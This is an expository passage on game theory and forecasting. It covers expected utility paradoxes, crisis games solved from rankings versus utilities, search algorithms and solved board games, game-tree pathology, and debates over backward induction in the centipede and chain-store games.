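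People do not always satisfy the axioms. In 1952 the French economist Maurice Allais asked people with a good knowledge of probability to choose one gamble from each of two pairs. In the first pair, most preferred an 89% chance of $5 million to a 90% chance of $1 million. In the second, most preferred $1 million for certain to a gamble with an 89% chance of $5 million, a 10% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Let $5 million have utility 1, nothing have utility 0 and $1 million have utility u. The first preference requires 0.89 > 0.90u, so u must be below 89/90. The second requires u > 0.89 + 0.10u, so u must be above 89/90, and therefore no utility function fits both preferences.

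Bonanno concludes that expected utility is better as a theory of how people should choose than as a description of how they do. Predictions based on utilities derived from one set of gambles may therefore be wrong for another.

### Doubt about the opponent's ranking

The Defender faces much the same problem if the Challenger is in full control but the Defender doesn't know the Challenger's ranking. A soft Challenger would back down if resisted, and a hard one would fight. If the Defender thinks the Challenger is hard with probability p, resisting is the same gamble as before, so the Defender again resists when 1 − p > c.

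The economist John Harsanyi pioneered the general theory of such games in 1967–68. In his approach, each player has one of several possible "types". A chance node at the start of the tree picks each player's type, and each player sees only their own. Doubt about a ranking then becomes a chance event that some players can't observe.

This also explains how war can happen when every player would rather keep the status quo than fight. Suppose the Challenger is equally likely to be hard or soft, and the Defender has a 60% chance of being the type with c = 0.7 and a 40% chance of being the type with c = 0.2. Suppose both types of Challenger would give up the status quo for a 60% chance of a concession, despite what happens if the Defender resists. Both types then challenge, so the Defender learns nothing about the Challenger's type and still expects an even chance of war if it resists. The type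 with c = 0.7 concedes and the type with c = 0.2 resists. The result is a 60% chance of a concession, a 20% chance of a back-down and a 20% chance of war. If neither type of Challenger would take that gamble, the status quo would survive, even with the same rankings.

In a real crisis, nobody gives the Defender these probabilities, and the Ellsberg paradox suggests that people may not act as if they had estimated them for themselves. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on drawing a red ball than a blue one, as if they thought there were fewer than 30 blue balls. The same people would rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow", as if they thought there were more than 30. No single estimate of the number of blue balls is consistent with both choices. A government guessing at a rival's ranking is in a similar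 position, so it may not act on any definite value of p.

### Simultaneous moves

When two players move at the same time, there may be no last choice for backward induction to start from. The analyst can still look for a Nash equilibrium in the smallest subgame, replace the subgame with the result, and continue upwards. Kamiński's *Generalized Backward Induction* (2019) calls this a "folk algorithm" that game theorists had used for half a century without a full formal justification. It proves that the method yields exactly the subgame-perfect equilibria, even in many infinite games. If some step has no equilibrium, the whole game has no subgame-perfect equilibrium.

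With rankings alone, this can easily happen, as it did in Matching Pennies. In the subgame below, which comes from Bonanno, Row's number is first in each cell.

| | Column plays C | Column plays D |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays A | 3, 1 | 0, 2 |
| Row plays B | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |

If Row plays A and Column plays C, Column would rather have played D. At A and D, Row would rather have played B. At B and D, Column would rather have played C, and at B and C, Row would rather have played A. So none of the four cells is an equilibrium. If the numbers only express rankings, the analyst has to stop here, and any larger game that contains this subgame has no subgame-perfect equilibrium.

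With cardinal utilities, the players can randomise. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's ordinary strategies, and Nash proved in 1951 that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if players may use them. Here, each player's probabilities must make the other indifferent between their two actions, because otherwise the other would pick the better one. If Column plays C with probability q, Row gets 3q from A and 1 − q from B, which are equal when q = 1/4. If Row plays A with probability r, Column gets r + 3(1 − r) from C and 2 from D, which are equal when r = 1/2.

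These probabilities depend on the sizes of the payoffs. Suppose Row values the top-left cell at 10 instead of 3. The order of Row's outcomes is unchanged, but Row is now indifferent when 10q = 1 − q, so Column plays C with probability 1/11. Oddly, making A more attractive to Row changes Column's behaviour but not Row's.

The change can also affect earlier moves. In Bonanno's game, a third player moves first, and her utilities for the four cells are 1 and 2 in the top row and 2 and 0 in the bottom row. Her expected utility from entering the subgame is 1.125 in the original version and about 1.045 in the version with 10. If she also had a safe alternative worth 1.1, she would enter in the first case and stay out in the second, although no player's ranking of the outcomes changes.

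### Hidden moves

Bonanno deters cheating by printing his exams on white and pink paper, so that neighbours have different colours. He may or may not have gone to the trouble of writing different questions for the two colours. A student who hasn't studied can hand in a blank exam and get a C, or copy from a neighbour. Copying earns an A if the versions are identical and an F if they differ.

The professor moves first and the student second, but the student can't see what the professor did. Game theorists represent this with an information set, a group of decision nodes that the player moving there can't tell apart. The student has one information set with two nodes and must make the same choice at both. Solving the nodes separately would give "copy" at one and "leave blank" at the other, a plan the student can't carry out. Because the two nodes share an information set, neither starts a subgame.

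The student prefers an A to a C and a C to an F, but this ranking isn't enough to decide whether to copy. If an A has utility 1, an F has utility 0 and a C has utility c, the student should copy when the chance that the versions are identical is greater than c. That chance depends on what the professor expects. If he would write two versions only to catch someone who copies, the game has no equilibrium without randomising. When he expects no copying he writes one version, but then the student copies, which gives him a reason to write two, and the student then stops copying.

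Hidden moves also weaken subgame perfection. When the Defender can't tell which type of Challenger it faces, its decision does not start a subgame, so that decision only has to be part of a Nash equilibrium of the larger game. The Defender could plan to resist even if it thought war almost certain, and the plan would be consistent with subgame perfection as long as it kept both types from challenging. Bonanno covers several stricter kinds of equilibrium that deal with this problem, but they also need more numbers, because players must assign probabilities to the nodes in each information set.

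### What a ranking can still rule out

Many utility functions fit any given ranking. An analyst who knows only the ranking can still rule out a strategy if it would be a bad choice under every one of these functions, whatever the player believes about the other players.

*Pure Strategy Dominance* (Börgers, 1993) gives an exact test of whether rankings alone can rule out a strategy s in games where players choose once. The analyst can discard s if, for every non-empty set of strategies the opponents might use, some alternative does at least as well as s against every member of the set and better against at least one. The alternative can differ from set to set. If some set has no such alternative, then some utility function that fits the ranking, together with some belief about the opponents' choices, makes s a best choice.

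A strategy s that fails the test is never a best choice. Whatever the player believes, they give positive probability to some set of opposing strategies. The alternative for that set never does worse than s and sometimes does better, so it has a higher expected utility under every utility function that fits the ranking.

*Revealing Sequential Rationality and Forward Induction* (Guarino, 2023) extends the test to games with successive moves by applying it at every information set the strategy allows play to reach. It then repeats the elimination, so that players take account of which strategies the others have already ruled out.

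This can solve some games with simultaneous moves using only rankings. In one of Guarino's examples, told here as a story, Ann can stay at home or go out. If she goes out, she and Bob separately choose between a concert and a football match. From best to worst, Ann ranks the outcomes as the concert together, staying at home, the match together, and going to different events. Bob ranks them as the match together, Ann staying at home, the concert together, and going to different events.

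Whatever Bob does, Ann is better off staying at home than going out to the match. So if Bob sees that she has gone out, he can infer that she is heading for the concert, and he goes there too. Ann foresees this and goes out. Inferring players' intentions from their earlier moves is called forward induction. Subgame perfection alone also allows an equilibrium in which Ann stays at home because both would choose the match if she went out.

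Guarino proved that in games with perfect information and no relevant ties, the repeated elimination gives the same outcome as backward induction. The surviving strategies may still differ from the backward-induction ones at nodes that play does not reach.

Another of his examples illustrates how much an analyst can lose by using only rankings. Ann again has an outside option, which is worth 0 to both players. If she turns it down, they play this game:

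| | Bob plays L | Bob plays R |
|---|---|---|
| Ann plays T | 3, 2 | 0, 1 |
| Ann plays M | 0, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Ann plays D | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the numbers are cardinal, Ann should never play D, because tossing a coin between T and M gives her 1.5 whatever Bob does. Once D is ruled out, Bob does better with L, so Ann plays T. If the numbers only express a ranking, D might be almost as good for Ann as her best outcome, and it would be a sensible choice if she had no idea what Bob would do. With only a ranking, elimination removes just the outside option and leaves six combinations of actions, whereas with cardinal numbers it leaves one.

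Some positions lie between these two. De Bruin (2007), in *Common knowledge of payoff uncertainty in games*, assumes that players know each other's utilities approximately, assigns no probabilities to the possible errors, and works out which strategies survive repeated elimination. Looking for an equilibrium that holds under every utility function compatible with the rankings is less promising. *α-Rank-Collections* (2022), a paper on games with uncertain utilities, notes that such equilibria rarely exist.

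An analyst who does know the probabilities can compare some gambles without any utilities. Suppose that resisting with an ally gives the Defender a 50% chance of a back-down, a 30% chance of a concession and a 20% chance of war, and that resisting alone gives it 40%, 20% and 40%. For every outcome in the Defender's ranking, resisting with the ally gives at least as high a chance of that outcome or a better one. The ally raises the chance of a back-down from 40% to 50%, and the chance of a concession or better from 60% to 80%.

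The ally is therefore an improvement under every utility function that fits the ranking. A gamble's expected utility is the utility of the worst outcome plus, for each better outcome, the gain in utility over the outcome ranked just below it, multiplied by the chance of getting that outcome or a better one. Every gain is positive, so raising these chances can only raise the total. The test does not help with the original choice between conceding and resisting at p = 0.5, because resisting gives a higher chance of a back-down but a lower chance of getting at least a concession.

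### Thresholds

When a ranking leaves a choice open, the analyst can work out the probability at which the choice would change. In the crisis, this gives a forecast such as "the Defender will resist if it thinks war is less likely than 1 − c". For c = 0.2 the threshold is 80%, and for c = 0.7 it is 30%. On any scale, a player facing a gamble between a best and a worst outcome should take it over a definite middle outcome when the chance of the worst is below

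(u(best) − u(middle)) / (u(best) − u(worst)).

Multiplying all the utilities by a positive number or adding a constant does not change this ratio.

A threshold is useful because the analyst rarely has to know it precisely. Suppose experts put the Defender's threshold between 60% and 80%, and its estimate of the risk of war between 30% and 50%. The Defender resists for any combination of values in these ranges. If the threshold could be anywhere from 30% to 60%, the ranges overlap and the forecast remains open, but the experts at least know that they need to debate whether the threshold is above the estimated risk.

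A single threshold may not be enough when there are more possible results. Suppose that resisting leads to a back-down with probability 0.3, the status quo with probability 0.4 and war with probability 0.3, and that the status quo has an unknown utility s. The Defender resists if 0.3 + 0.4s is greater than c.

The ranking still narrows this down, because s must lie between c and 1. If c is below 0.5, the Defender resists whatever s is, since even 0.3 + 0.4c is then greater than c. If c is 0.7 or more, it concedes whatever s is. The analyst needs to estimate s only when c is between 0.5 and 0.7. In larger trees, the conditions can involve many unknown utilities and probabilities, and may then be too complicated to be much use.

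### How much to invent

Rankings are attractive mainly because the analyst has to invent less. With utilities, the analyst has to claim to know c, and in a standard game the players must also know each other's utilities, which is a lot to assume about two hostile governments. Guarino adds that even if an experimenter uses lotteries to measure someone's attitude to risk, that attitude may not carry over to a game against other people.

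However, leaving out the numbers still involves a judgement about risk. An analyst who draws the crisis without a chance node, and with a Challenger that is sure to back down, in effect sets p to zero and predicts that the Defender will resist and the status quo will survive. But if the true risk of war is 50% and c is 0.7, the Defender concedes. The forecast is wrong because the tree leaves out the risk of war, even though the outcomes are ranked correctly.

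The case for utilities is that real decisions involve risk, and a ranking doesn't show how strongly a player prefers one outcome to another. A government may be willing to risk a war over its capital but not over an uninhabited island, even if it ranks the possible outcomes of the two disputes in the same order.

But unmeasured utilities do not supply the missing information. In the crisis, for any risk of war strictly between 10% and 100%, some value of c that fits the ranking makes the Defender resist, and another makes it concede. An analyst who is free to choose c can therefore get either result, so the calculation adds nothing to the analyst's own opinion.

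The objection to invented utilities is strongest when an analyst assigns them to every outcome in the tree, which is seldom necessary. It is better to solve as much as possible with rankings, then look for choices where a gamble could turn out either better or worse than the alternative, and estimate thresholds only for those. The crisis with the unreliable commander has one such choice. The analyst needs to know whether the risk of war is below the highest risk the Defender would accept to avoid a concession, and needs no utilities for the Challenger.

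## Computing large trees and checking every ranking

The crisis tree is small enough to solve by hand, with three decisions and four endings. Checkers has about 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions, so nobody could write out its tree. Programmers have still worked out how the game ends under perfect play, because most of a large tree has no effect on the result. A computer can also solve a small tree thousands of times, once for every ranking the players might have.

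### Minimax and alpha-beta pruning

In chess or checkers, whatever is better for one player is worse for the other, so a single ranking describes both players' preferences. Computer scientists call backward induction in such games minimax. One player always picks the highest-ranked ending available, and the other picks the lowest. In the tree below, White moves, Black replies and the game ends. The numbers give White's ranking of the nine endings, from 9 (best) to 1 (worst).

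```
White
├── left
│   └── Black
│       ├── a (4)
│       ├── b (8)
│       └── c (6)
├── middle
│   └── Black
│       ├── d (2)
│       ├── e (9)   skipped
│       └── f (5)   skipped
└── right
    └── Black
        ├── g (7)
        ├── h (3)
        └── i (1)   skipped
```

Black would answer left with a, middle with d and right with i. White prefers a to the other two and goes left.

Alpha-beta pruning finds the same move without looking at every ending. A program that goes through the tree from top to bottom first finds that left gives White ending a. In the middle it finds d, which White ranks below a. If White went to the middle, Black could pick d, and would pick something else only if that were even worse for White. So the middle is worse than left whatever e and f are, and the program skips both. On the right, g ranks above a, so the program keeps looking and finds h, which ranks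 below a. It then skips i. This shows that right is worse than left, but not which ending Black would choose there.

Alpha and beta are bounds, the best results that each player can already secure. The program needs only White's bound because this tree is so shallow.

The savings depend on the order of the search. A program that searched the same tree from bottom to top would skip nothing. A full tree with b moves at every turn and d turns has about bᵈ positions. *Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch, Björnsson and colleagues, 2007) explains that, in the best case, alpha-beta examines only about the square root of that number. A program with good move ordering can therefore search about twice as deep with the same amount of computation.

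Like minimax, alpha-beta pruning only ever asks which of two endings ranks higher, so it needs no utilities either.

### Three or more players

With three players, a single ranking no longer describes everyone's preferences. Luckhart and Irani introduced an algorithm for this case, called max-n, in the 1980s. *Visualising Multiplayer Game Spaces* (2022) describes it along with alternatives. Max-n gives each ending a list of ranks, one per player. Whoever moves picks the branch whose list is best for them, and the whole list moves up the tree. This is ordinary backward induction, so it works with ordinal rankings.

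Ties can cause serious problems here. Suppose government A can propose a treaty or do nothing. If A proposes one, government B can walk out or accept arbitration. If B accepts, an arbitrator, C, picks one of two drafts. Higher numbers are better.

| Ending | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No proposal | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| B walks out | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Draft 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Draft 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 |

C likes the two drafts equally. If C would pick draft 1, B accepts arbitration, A proposes the treaty, and everyone gets their best result. If C would pick draft 2, B would walk out, so A does nothing. All three, including C, are then worse off than if C would pick draft 1. A max-n program that always takes the first of two equal branches reports only one of these results. Tie-breaking can't change the result in chess, because when one player ranks two outcomes equally, so does the other.

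Alpha-beta pruning no longer applies either, as *Study and Improvement of Search Algorithms in Multi-Player Perfect-Information Games* (2026) points out. It relied on the fact that an ending Black likes is bad for White. Draft 1 is the best ending for both A and B, so finding it is no reason to abandon the branch.

Some programs restore pruning by assuming that all the other players form a coalition against the one who is choosing. This method, called paranoid search, beats max-n in four-player chess. In the treaty example, though, A would never make a proposal under this assumption, even if C were certain to pick draft 1, because A would expect B to walk out just to hurt A. The assumption is a bad one for forecasting what governments with some common interests will do.

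### Games that computers have solved

Researchers distinguish several degrees of solving a game. A weak solution gives the result of perfect play from the starting position and a strategy that secures that result against any opponent. A strong solution gives the result and the best move in every position that can arise.

Weak and strong solutions differ in much the same way as Nash equilibrium and subgame perfection. Two players who follow weak solutions are in a Nash equilibrium, but a strategy that guarantees a draw may miss a win after the opponent blunders. A strong solution must also be correct in the positions that follow a blunder.

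Schaeffer and colleagues weakly solved checkers in 2007 and found that it is a draw. They had started in 1989, stopped in 1996 because the computers of the time were not powerful enough, and resumed in 2001. They used backward induction to evaluate all 39 trillion positions with ten or fewer pieces, starting with one piece on the board, then two, and so on. They then searched forward from the start of the game until they reached these positions. The forward search took roughly 10¹⁴ computations, so the proof needed fewer than one in a million of the game's positions.

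Othello, a game in which players flip each other's discs, has about 10²⁸ positions. Takizawa (2023), in *Othello is Solved*, reported a weak solution in which perfect play also ends in a draw. He reduced the game to about 1.5 billion positions with 36 empty squares, and solving those required searching about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ positions. His program never loses when it plays from the starting position, but it isn't guaranteed to take advantage of an opponent's mistake.

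Newer results cover smaller boards. *Semi-Strongly Solved* (Takizawa, 2024; journal version November 2026) defines a level of solution between weak and strong. One player follows a fixed perfect strategy, the other may play anything, and the solution must be exact in every position that can then occur. Solving 6×6 Othello at this level took about 43 billion positions, 32 times as many as a weak solution, although a program needs only 97 million of them to play. An attempt to list every reachable position ran out of storage at 4.5 trillion, with only 25 of the 36 squares filled.

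Go is much further from a solution. Kharma and Schintke (2026), in *Solving Go under Positional Superko*, solved boards with up to 30 points, while the standard board has 361. Their rules forbid recreating any earlier whole-board position. On a 4×7 board, Black wins by 12 points under these rules, whereas in an earlier solution under different conventions, Black captures everything and wins by 28. Both solutions are correct, but their conventions differ over whether a pass allows a player to recapture and how many passes end the game, which matters only in the last few moves. A forecaster who ranks every outcome correctly could still predict the wrong result by misunderstanding what the players may do at the end.

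Chess has somewhere between 10⁴⁰ and 10⁵⁰ positions, and nobody has solved it. In *The fundamental theorem of finite games*, Hamkins (2025) thinks it is probably a draw.

In computations this long, some stored value may well be wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that an error 40 moves from the start would almost never change the final result. Kharma and Schintke tested this kind of claim by reversing the winner of a stored position in 28,623 cases, and only one reversal changed the final result. A wrong value affects the result only if it changes the choice at one node, then at the node above it, and so on to the root. Usually some player along the way has another branch that is just as good.

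### When deeper search gives worse moves

A chess program can't search to the end of the game, so it stops after some number of moves and estimates how good the resulting positions are, for example by counting the pieces. It then runs minimax as if these estimates were correct. The value at every ending of the shortened tree may be slightly wrong, which is very different from one error in a large and otherwise correct tree.

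In some games, searching deeper gives worse moves, an effect called game-tree pathology. Dana Nau and Donald Beal discovered it independently in the early 1980s (Zuckerman, Wilson and Nau, 2018, *Avoiding game-tree pathology in 2-player adversarial search*), and Judea Pearl studied it soon afterwards. Programmers had assumed that searching deeper would give better moves, as it nearly always did in chess and checkers.

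Nau (1980), in *Pathology on Game Trees*, used a very regular model. Every position is a forced win for one player or the other, and every position offers the same number of moves. Wherever the choice matters, m moves are right and n are wrong. The program's estimates contain errors, which are independent of one another and equally likely everywhere. Nau proved that for almost every pattern of error, and for all but finitely many values of m and n, deeper search brings the chance of a correct move closer and closer to m/(m + n). That is the chance of getting it right by picking at random. (If the search reaches the real end of the game, the problem disappears.)

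Zuckerman and colleagues analyze a single step of such a search, which shows how the problem arises. Suppose a player has two moves, and the program labels each resulting position a win or a loss for that player, with a 10% chance of error.

- If both moves win, the program misjudges the position only when both labels are wrong, which has a 1% chance.
- If one move wins and the other loses, it has to get the winning move wrong and the losing move right, which has a 9% chance.
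- If both moves lose, one wrong label is enough to make the position look won. The chance of this is 1 − 0.9², or 19%.

So a step of search reduces errors in some positions and nearly doubles them in others. In Nau's trees the increases win out. Take the tree with one right and one wrong move wherever the choice matters, and keep the 10% error. Repeating the calculation level by level gives these results:

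| Moves searched ahead | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the right move | 90% | 83% | 73% | 64% | 57% | 53% |

As the search gets deeper, the right and wrong moves more often get the same value, and the program has to pick between them at random.

Chess programs mostly avoid this pathology, and the most widely supported explanation is that neighbouring positions in chess are similar. A player who is a queen ahead will usually still be ahead a move later and usually have several winning moves, so a search misses the win only if several estimates are wrong at once. When researchers removed this similarity from artificial games, the pathology appeared.

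Chess games can also end suddenly, so a deeper search finds some positions whose value is certain. Abramson (2013), in *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax*, compared two versions of a program. Searching deeper made the program play worse when it recognised wins only at the bottom of the tree, but not when it recognised them at various levels.

The kind of error also matters. Zuckerman and colleagues describe experiments on chess endings with king and rook against king, which found that deeper search can make the estimates less accurate but the moves better. Minimax uses only the order of the estimates, and the errors preserved that order because they pushed all the estimates in roughly the same direction.

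In *When is it better not to look ahead?*, Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010) found that even in chess, between 5.5% and 9.2% of positions in two endgames were pathological. The African board game kalah was pathological throughout when players had enough moves to choose from. In simulations, the effect was strongest when players had many moves to choose from each turn, neighbouring positions had little in common, and estimates took only a few different values.

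### Trees with guessed rankings

A forecaster's tree has some of these features. It might sort endings into a few coarse categories such as "concession" and "war", and its rankings of them are guesses. Errors combine in the same way in such a tree, but none of the experiments involved governments or companies, so they don't show that adding moves to a political forecast makes it worse.

The original crisis involved three comparisons. If a forecaster has a 90% chance of getting each one right, and the errors are independent, the chance of getting all three right is 73%. A mistake doesn't always change the outcome, but a single swap in the Challenger's ranking changed it from the status quo to a concession.

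Adding options can also make a forecast worse, because each one gives the forecaster another chance to make a mistake. Suppose all of a government's other options are worse than giving in, and a forecaster judges each independently, with a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it is better. The chance of making at least one such mistake is 19% with two options, 41% with five, and 65% with ten.

It therefore makes sense to end a branch where there is good evidence about how the players rank what follows, even if more moves are possible. A forecaster can also solve the tree with and without its last moves. If the answers differ, the forecast depends on the rankings at the bottom of the tree, which are often the hardest to judge.

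Errors can also be correlated. Someone who underestimates a government's fear of war will make the same mistake throughout the tree, so ten branches that agree may all depend on the same wrong guess.

### All 576 pairs of rankings

A forecaster can solve the tree for every possible pair of rankings instead of guessing. Four outcomes have 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 strict orders, so there are 24 × 24 = 576 pairs of rankings for the Challenger and the Defender. A computer could go through them one by one, but the results for the crisis tree are easy to count by hand.

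1. At the last node, the Challenger picks whichever it prefers of back-down and war.
2. The Defender compares that outcome with a concession. Whichever outcome it is, the Defender prefers to concede in 12 of its 24 rankings and to resist in the other 12.
3. If the Defender would concede, the Challenger chooses between the status quo and a concession. It prefers each in 12 of its rankings. This gives 12 × 12 = 144 pairs that end in a concession and 144 that end in the status quo.
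4. If the Defender would resist, the Challenger can in effect have its favourite of the status quo, back-down and war. Each of these is the favourite in 8 of its rankings, which gives 8 × 12 = 96 pairs for each outcome.

| Result | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Status quo | 144 + 96 = 240 | 41.7% |
| Concession | 144 | 25.0% |
| Back-down | 96 | 16.7% |
| War | 96 | 16.7% |

The derivation also shows that war occurs in this tree exactly when the Challenger prefers war both to backing down and to the status quo, and the Defender prefers war to conceding. A forecaster who is sure that any one of these three conditions is false can rule out war, provided the tree is right and the players know each other's rankings.

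The count is more useful after the forecaster has removed the rankings that nobody believes. Suppose experts agree that the Challenger prefers a concession to the status quo and the status quo to backing down. They also agree that the Defender prefers the Challenger backing down to the status quo, and the status quo to conceding. They disagree only about where each side ranks war. War can go in four places in each ranking, so 16 pairs of rankings remain.

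| Challenger ranks war | Defender ranks war last (1 ranking) | Defender ranks war above conceding (3 rankings) |
|---|---|---|
| last | status quo | status quo |
| third | concession | status quo |
| second | concession | war |
| first | concession | war |

Seven of the 16 pairs lead to the status quo, three to a concession and six to war. The experts can now see which of their disagreements affect the outcome. For example, they don't need to argue about whether the Challenger ranks war first or second, because the result is the same.

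Counting pairs gives a Challenger that ranks war first the same weight as one that ranks it last, so six pairs out of 16 does not mean a 37.5% chance of war. War's share was 16.7% in the full count. It rose to 37.5% after the experts ruled out some rankings, although they had said nothing about how much either side wants war.

The shares also depend on how the forecaster divides up the outcomes. Suppose the Challenger's last choice is between backing down, a limited war and a full war. There are now five outcomes and 120 × 120 = 14,400 pairs of rankings. Either kind of war results in 3,600 of them, so the share for war rises from 16.7% to 25%. This increase comes from counting war as two outcomes and is not evidence that war is more likely.

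To get a probability, the forecaster has to estimate how likely the rankings are. Suppose experts give a 5% chance that the Challenger prefers war to the status quo, and a 40% chance that the Defender prefers war to conceding. If these are independent, the chance of war in this tree is 0.05 × 0.4 = 2%. That figure leaves out wars that begin because one side misjudges the other, since both sides know the rankings in this tree. It depends only on the probability that the conditions for war hold, not on how many pairs of rankings lead to war.

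## Arguments over whether rational players must follow backward induction

A forecaster who has the right game tree and the right rankings can still predict the wrong outcome, because the players may not reason as backward induction assumes. Careless or tired players might depart from it, and since the 1980s several game theorists have argued that perfectly rational players might too.

### The centipede and the chain store

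In 1981 the economist Robert Rosenthal described a game that later writers named the centipede, after the many legs of its tree. Two players take turns choosing whether to stop the game or let it continue. The four-move version below uses the payoffs from the game theorist Robert Aumann's *On the Centipede Game* (1998), with Ann's payoff listed first.

```
1 Ann ──────► 2 Bob ──────► 3 Ann ──────► 4 Bob ──────► 6, 5
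  │             │             │             │
 stop          stop          stop          stop
  │             │             │             │
 2, 1          1, 4          4, 3          3, 6
```

At node 4 Bob stops, because he prefers 6 to 5. Ann therefore expects 3 if she continues at node 3, so she stops there for 4. Bob then stops at node 2, for 4 instead of 3, and Ann stops at node 1, for 2 instead of 1. The game ends at once, although both players prefer any of the last three endings. In a version with 100 moves, the players would get 102 and 101 if nobody ever stopped, but backward induction still gives them 2 and 1.

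Many people find this hard to accept, and in laboratories players usually continue for at least a few moves.

Selten raised a similar doubt about his own theory in 1978. Suppose the monopolist from Bonanno's example is a chain with a store in each of 20 towns. In each town in turn, a different newcomer decides whether to enter after seeing what happened in the earlier towns. As before, if the newcomer goes elsewhere, it earns $1 million and the chain earns $5 million in that town. If the newcomer enters, they earn $2 million each by sharing the market, or nothing in a price war.

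In the last town the chain has nobody left to deter, so it shares, and the newcomer enters. Fighting in the 19th town can't change this, so the chain shares there too, and so on back to the first town. All 20 newcomers enter, and the chain makes $40 million. If fighting the first two newcomers scared off the next 15, and the chain shared with the last three, it would make $81 million.

Selten accepted the logic of the induction but said that he would fight the early newcomers. "I would be very surprised if it failed to work," he wrote, as quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* entry. He had not met anyone who said they would follow the induction.

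### Explaining a surprising move

Ann stops at node 1 because she expects Bob to stop at node 2. Bob would stop there because he expects a rational Ann to stop at node 3. But Bob gets a turn only if Ann has continued at node 1, which a rational Ann would not do according to backward induction. The method therefore assumes that Bob still believes Ann is rational just after he has seen evidence that she is not.

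What Bob should do depends on how he explains Ann's move. The economist Elchanan Ben-Porath lists three explanations in *Rationality, Nash Equilibrium and Backward Induction in Perfect Information Games* (1992). The table applies these and a fourth, that Ann's hand slipped, to Aumann's payoffs, treated here as cardinal utilities.

| Bob's explanation | What he expects from Ann at node 3 | His better choice at node 2 |
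|---|---|---|
| Ann meant to stop but slipped | She stops | Stop, for 4 instead of 3 |
| Ann chooses at random | An even chance of either move | Continue, for 4.5 on average |
| Ann thinks Bob chooses at random | She continues | Continue, for 6 |
| Ann is rational, but expects Bob to think she chooses at random | She stops | Stop, for 4 instead of 3 |

Ben-Porath doesn't think any of his three options is clearly the most plausible. If Ann can't be sure which one Bob will adopt, continuing may be sensible. She gets 1 if Bob stops and 4 if he continues and she then stops at node 3, so continuing is better for her than stopping at once if the chance that Bob continues is more than one in three.

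### Aumann's theorem

In *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* (1995), Aumann proved that if rationality is common knowledge in a finite game with perfect information and no relevant ties, play reaches the backward-induction outcome.

His model, which Apt and Simon restate, is a set of possible states, each specifying a full strategy for every player. Each player's information divides the states into groups. The player knows which group contains the true state but can't tell apart the states within it. A player knows a fact if it holds in every state of that group. Since the true state is always in the group, nobody can know something false.

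Aumann calls a player substantively rational if, at each of their nodes, they know of no other strategy that would give them a better result from that node onwards. This has to hold even at nodes that the player knows play will never reach. The definition is weak in another respect, because the player only has to avoid plans that they know to be worse and needn't maximize expected utility. It therefore works with rankings alone.

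In the four-move centipede, the proof goes like this:

1. Bob is rational, so his strategy stops at node 4. Otherwise he would know that stopping there was better.
2. Ann knows that Bob is rational, so she knows that his strategy stops at node 4. Hers must then stop at node 3.
3. Bob knows that Ann is rational and that she knows he is. He therefore knows that her strategy stops at node 3, and his must stop at node 2.
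4. Ann knows everything in step 3, so her strategy stops at node 1.

The general proof works up from the last nodes in the same way. Throughout, "knows" refers to what the players know before the game begins, so no step depends on what Bob would think if he reached node 2.

The theorem itself is not in dispute, and Capretta, in *Common Knowledge as a Coinductive Modality*, checked it with Coq, the program that Le Roux used. The proof doesn't need full common knowledge. Three layers of "Ann knows that Bob knows" are enough for four moves, though 100 moves would need 99. Balkenborg and Winter, in *A necessary and sufficient epistemic condition for playing backward induction*, treat each node as if it belonged to a separate player. They find that players have to know only that later players will be rational, and don't have to believe that earlier players were.

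### The objections of Binmore, Reny and Stalnaker

The economist Ken Binmore criticized backward induction in 1987 and returned to it after Aumann's theorem appeared. In *Rationality and Backward Induction*, he accepts that the conclusion follows from the premises, but thinks the model leaves out something essential, a way to describe irrational players as well as rational ones. He reasons that a rational player stays on the backward-induction path because of what would happen after leaving it. Leaving it would be irrational, and the other players would be foolish to ignore that evidence of irrationality when they respond.

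Aumann insisted that his theorem does not cover what players would do if they left the backward-induction path. Binmore replied that the theorem then can't explain why staying on the path is rational, since judging a move requires comparing it with the alternatives.

He illustrates this with a Nash equilibrium of a three-move centipede, which also exists in the four-move version above. Ann stops at node 1, and Bob plans to continue at node 2 with probability 1/3. Ann would get 2 on average by continuing and 2 by stopping, so both choices are rational for her. Binmore thinks this equilibrium is more relevant than the subgame-perfect one. If Bob were even slightly more likely to continue, Ann would continue too, so the step from perfect common knowledge to something slightly weaker need not be as abrupt as Aumann thought.

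In *Rational Behaviour in Extensive-Form Games* (1995), Philip Reny challenges the assumption itself, arguing that rationality can't remain common belief throughout every possible play of the game. In the centipede, suppose that rationality were still common belief at node 2. Bob would then expect Ann to stop at node 3, so he would stop. Ann made the previous move and has learned nothing since, so when she continued, she must already have expected Bob to stop. She therefore gave up 2 for 1, which is irrational, so rationality can't be common belief at node 2.

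Common belief in rationality can therefore hold at the start and fail after a single move. Reny argues that once it may fail, a player can rationally depart from subgame perfection. His earlier article *Rationality in Extensive-Form Games* (1992) describes game theory as a book that anyone can consult for the rational move. If the book's rational move for Ann at node 1 is to stop, Bob knows at node 2 that she hasn't followed the book, and he has to judge whether she will follow it later.

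The philosopher Robert Stalnaker went further and constructed a model in which rationality is common knowledge but play doesn't reach the backward-induction outcome. The game below shows how this can happen. Ann and Bob always receive the same payoff.

```
Ann ──────► Bob ──────► Ann ──────► 3, 3
 │           │           │
stop        stop        stop
 │           │           │
2, 2        1, 1        0, 0
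```

Backward induction has everyone continue, for 3 each. But suppose Ann's strategy is to stop at her first turn and continue at her second, Bob's is to stop, and both know this. If Ann continued at her first turn, Bob would learn he had been wrong about her, and he might fear that she would stop at her second turn and leave them both with 0. He would stop to avoid that. Ann knows this, so she stops at once and takes 2 instead of 1.

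Both players are rational at every node by Stalnaker's standard, because Bob's choice makes sense given what he would believe if he had to make it. Bob is irrational by Aumann's standard, because he knows before the game that Ann's strategy continues at the last node, and therefore that continuing would be better for him.

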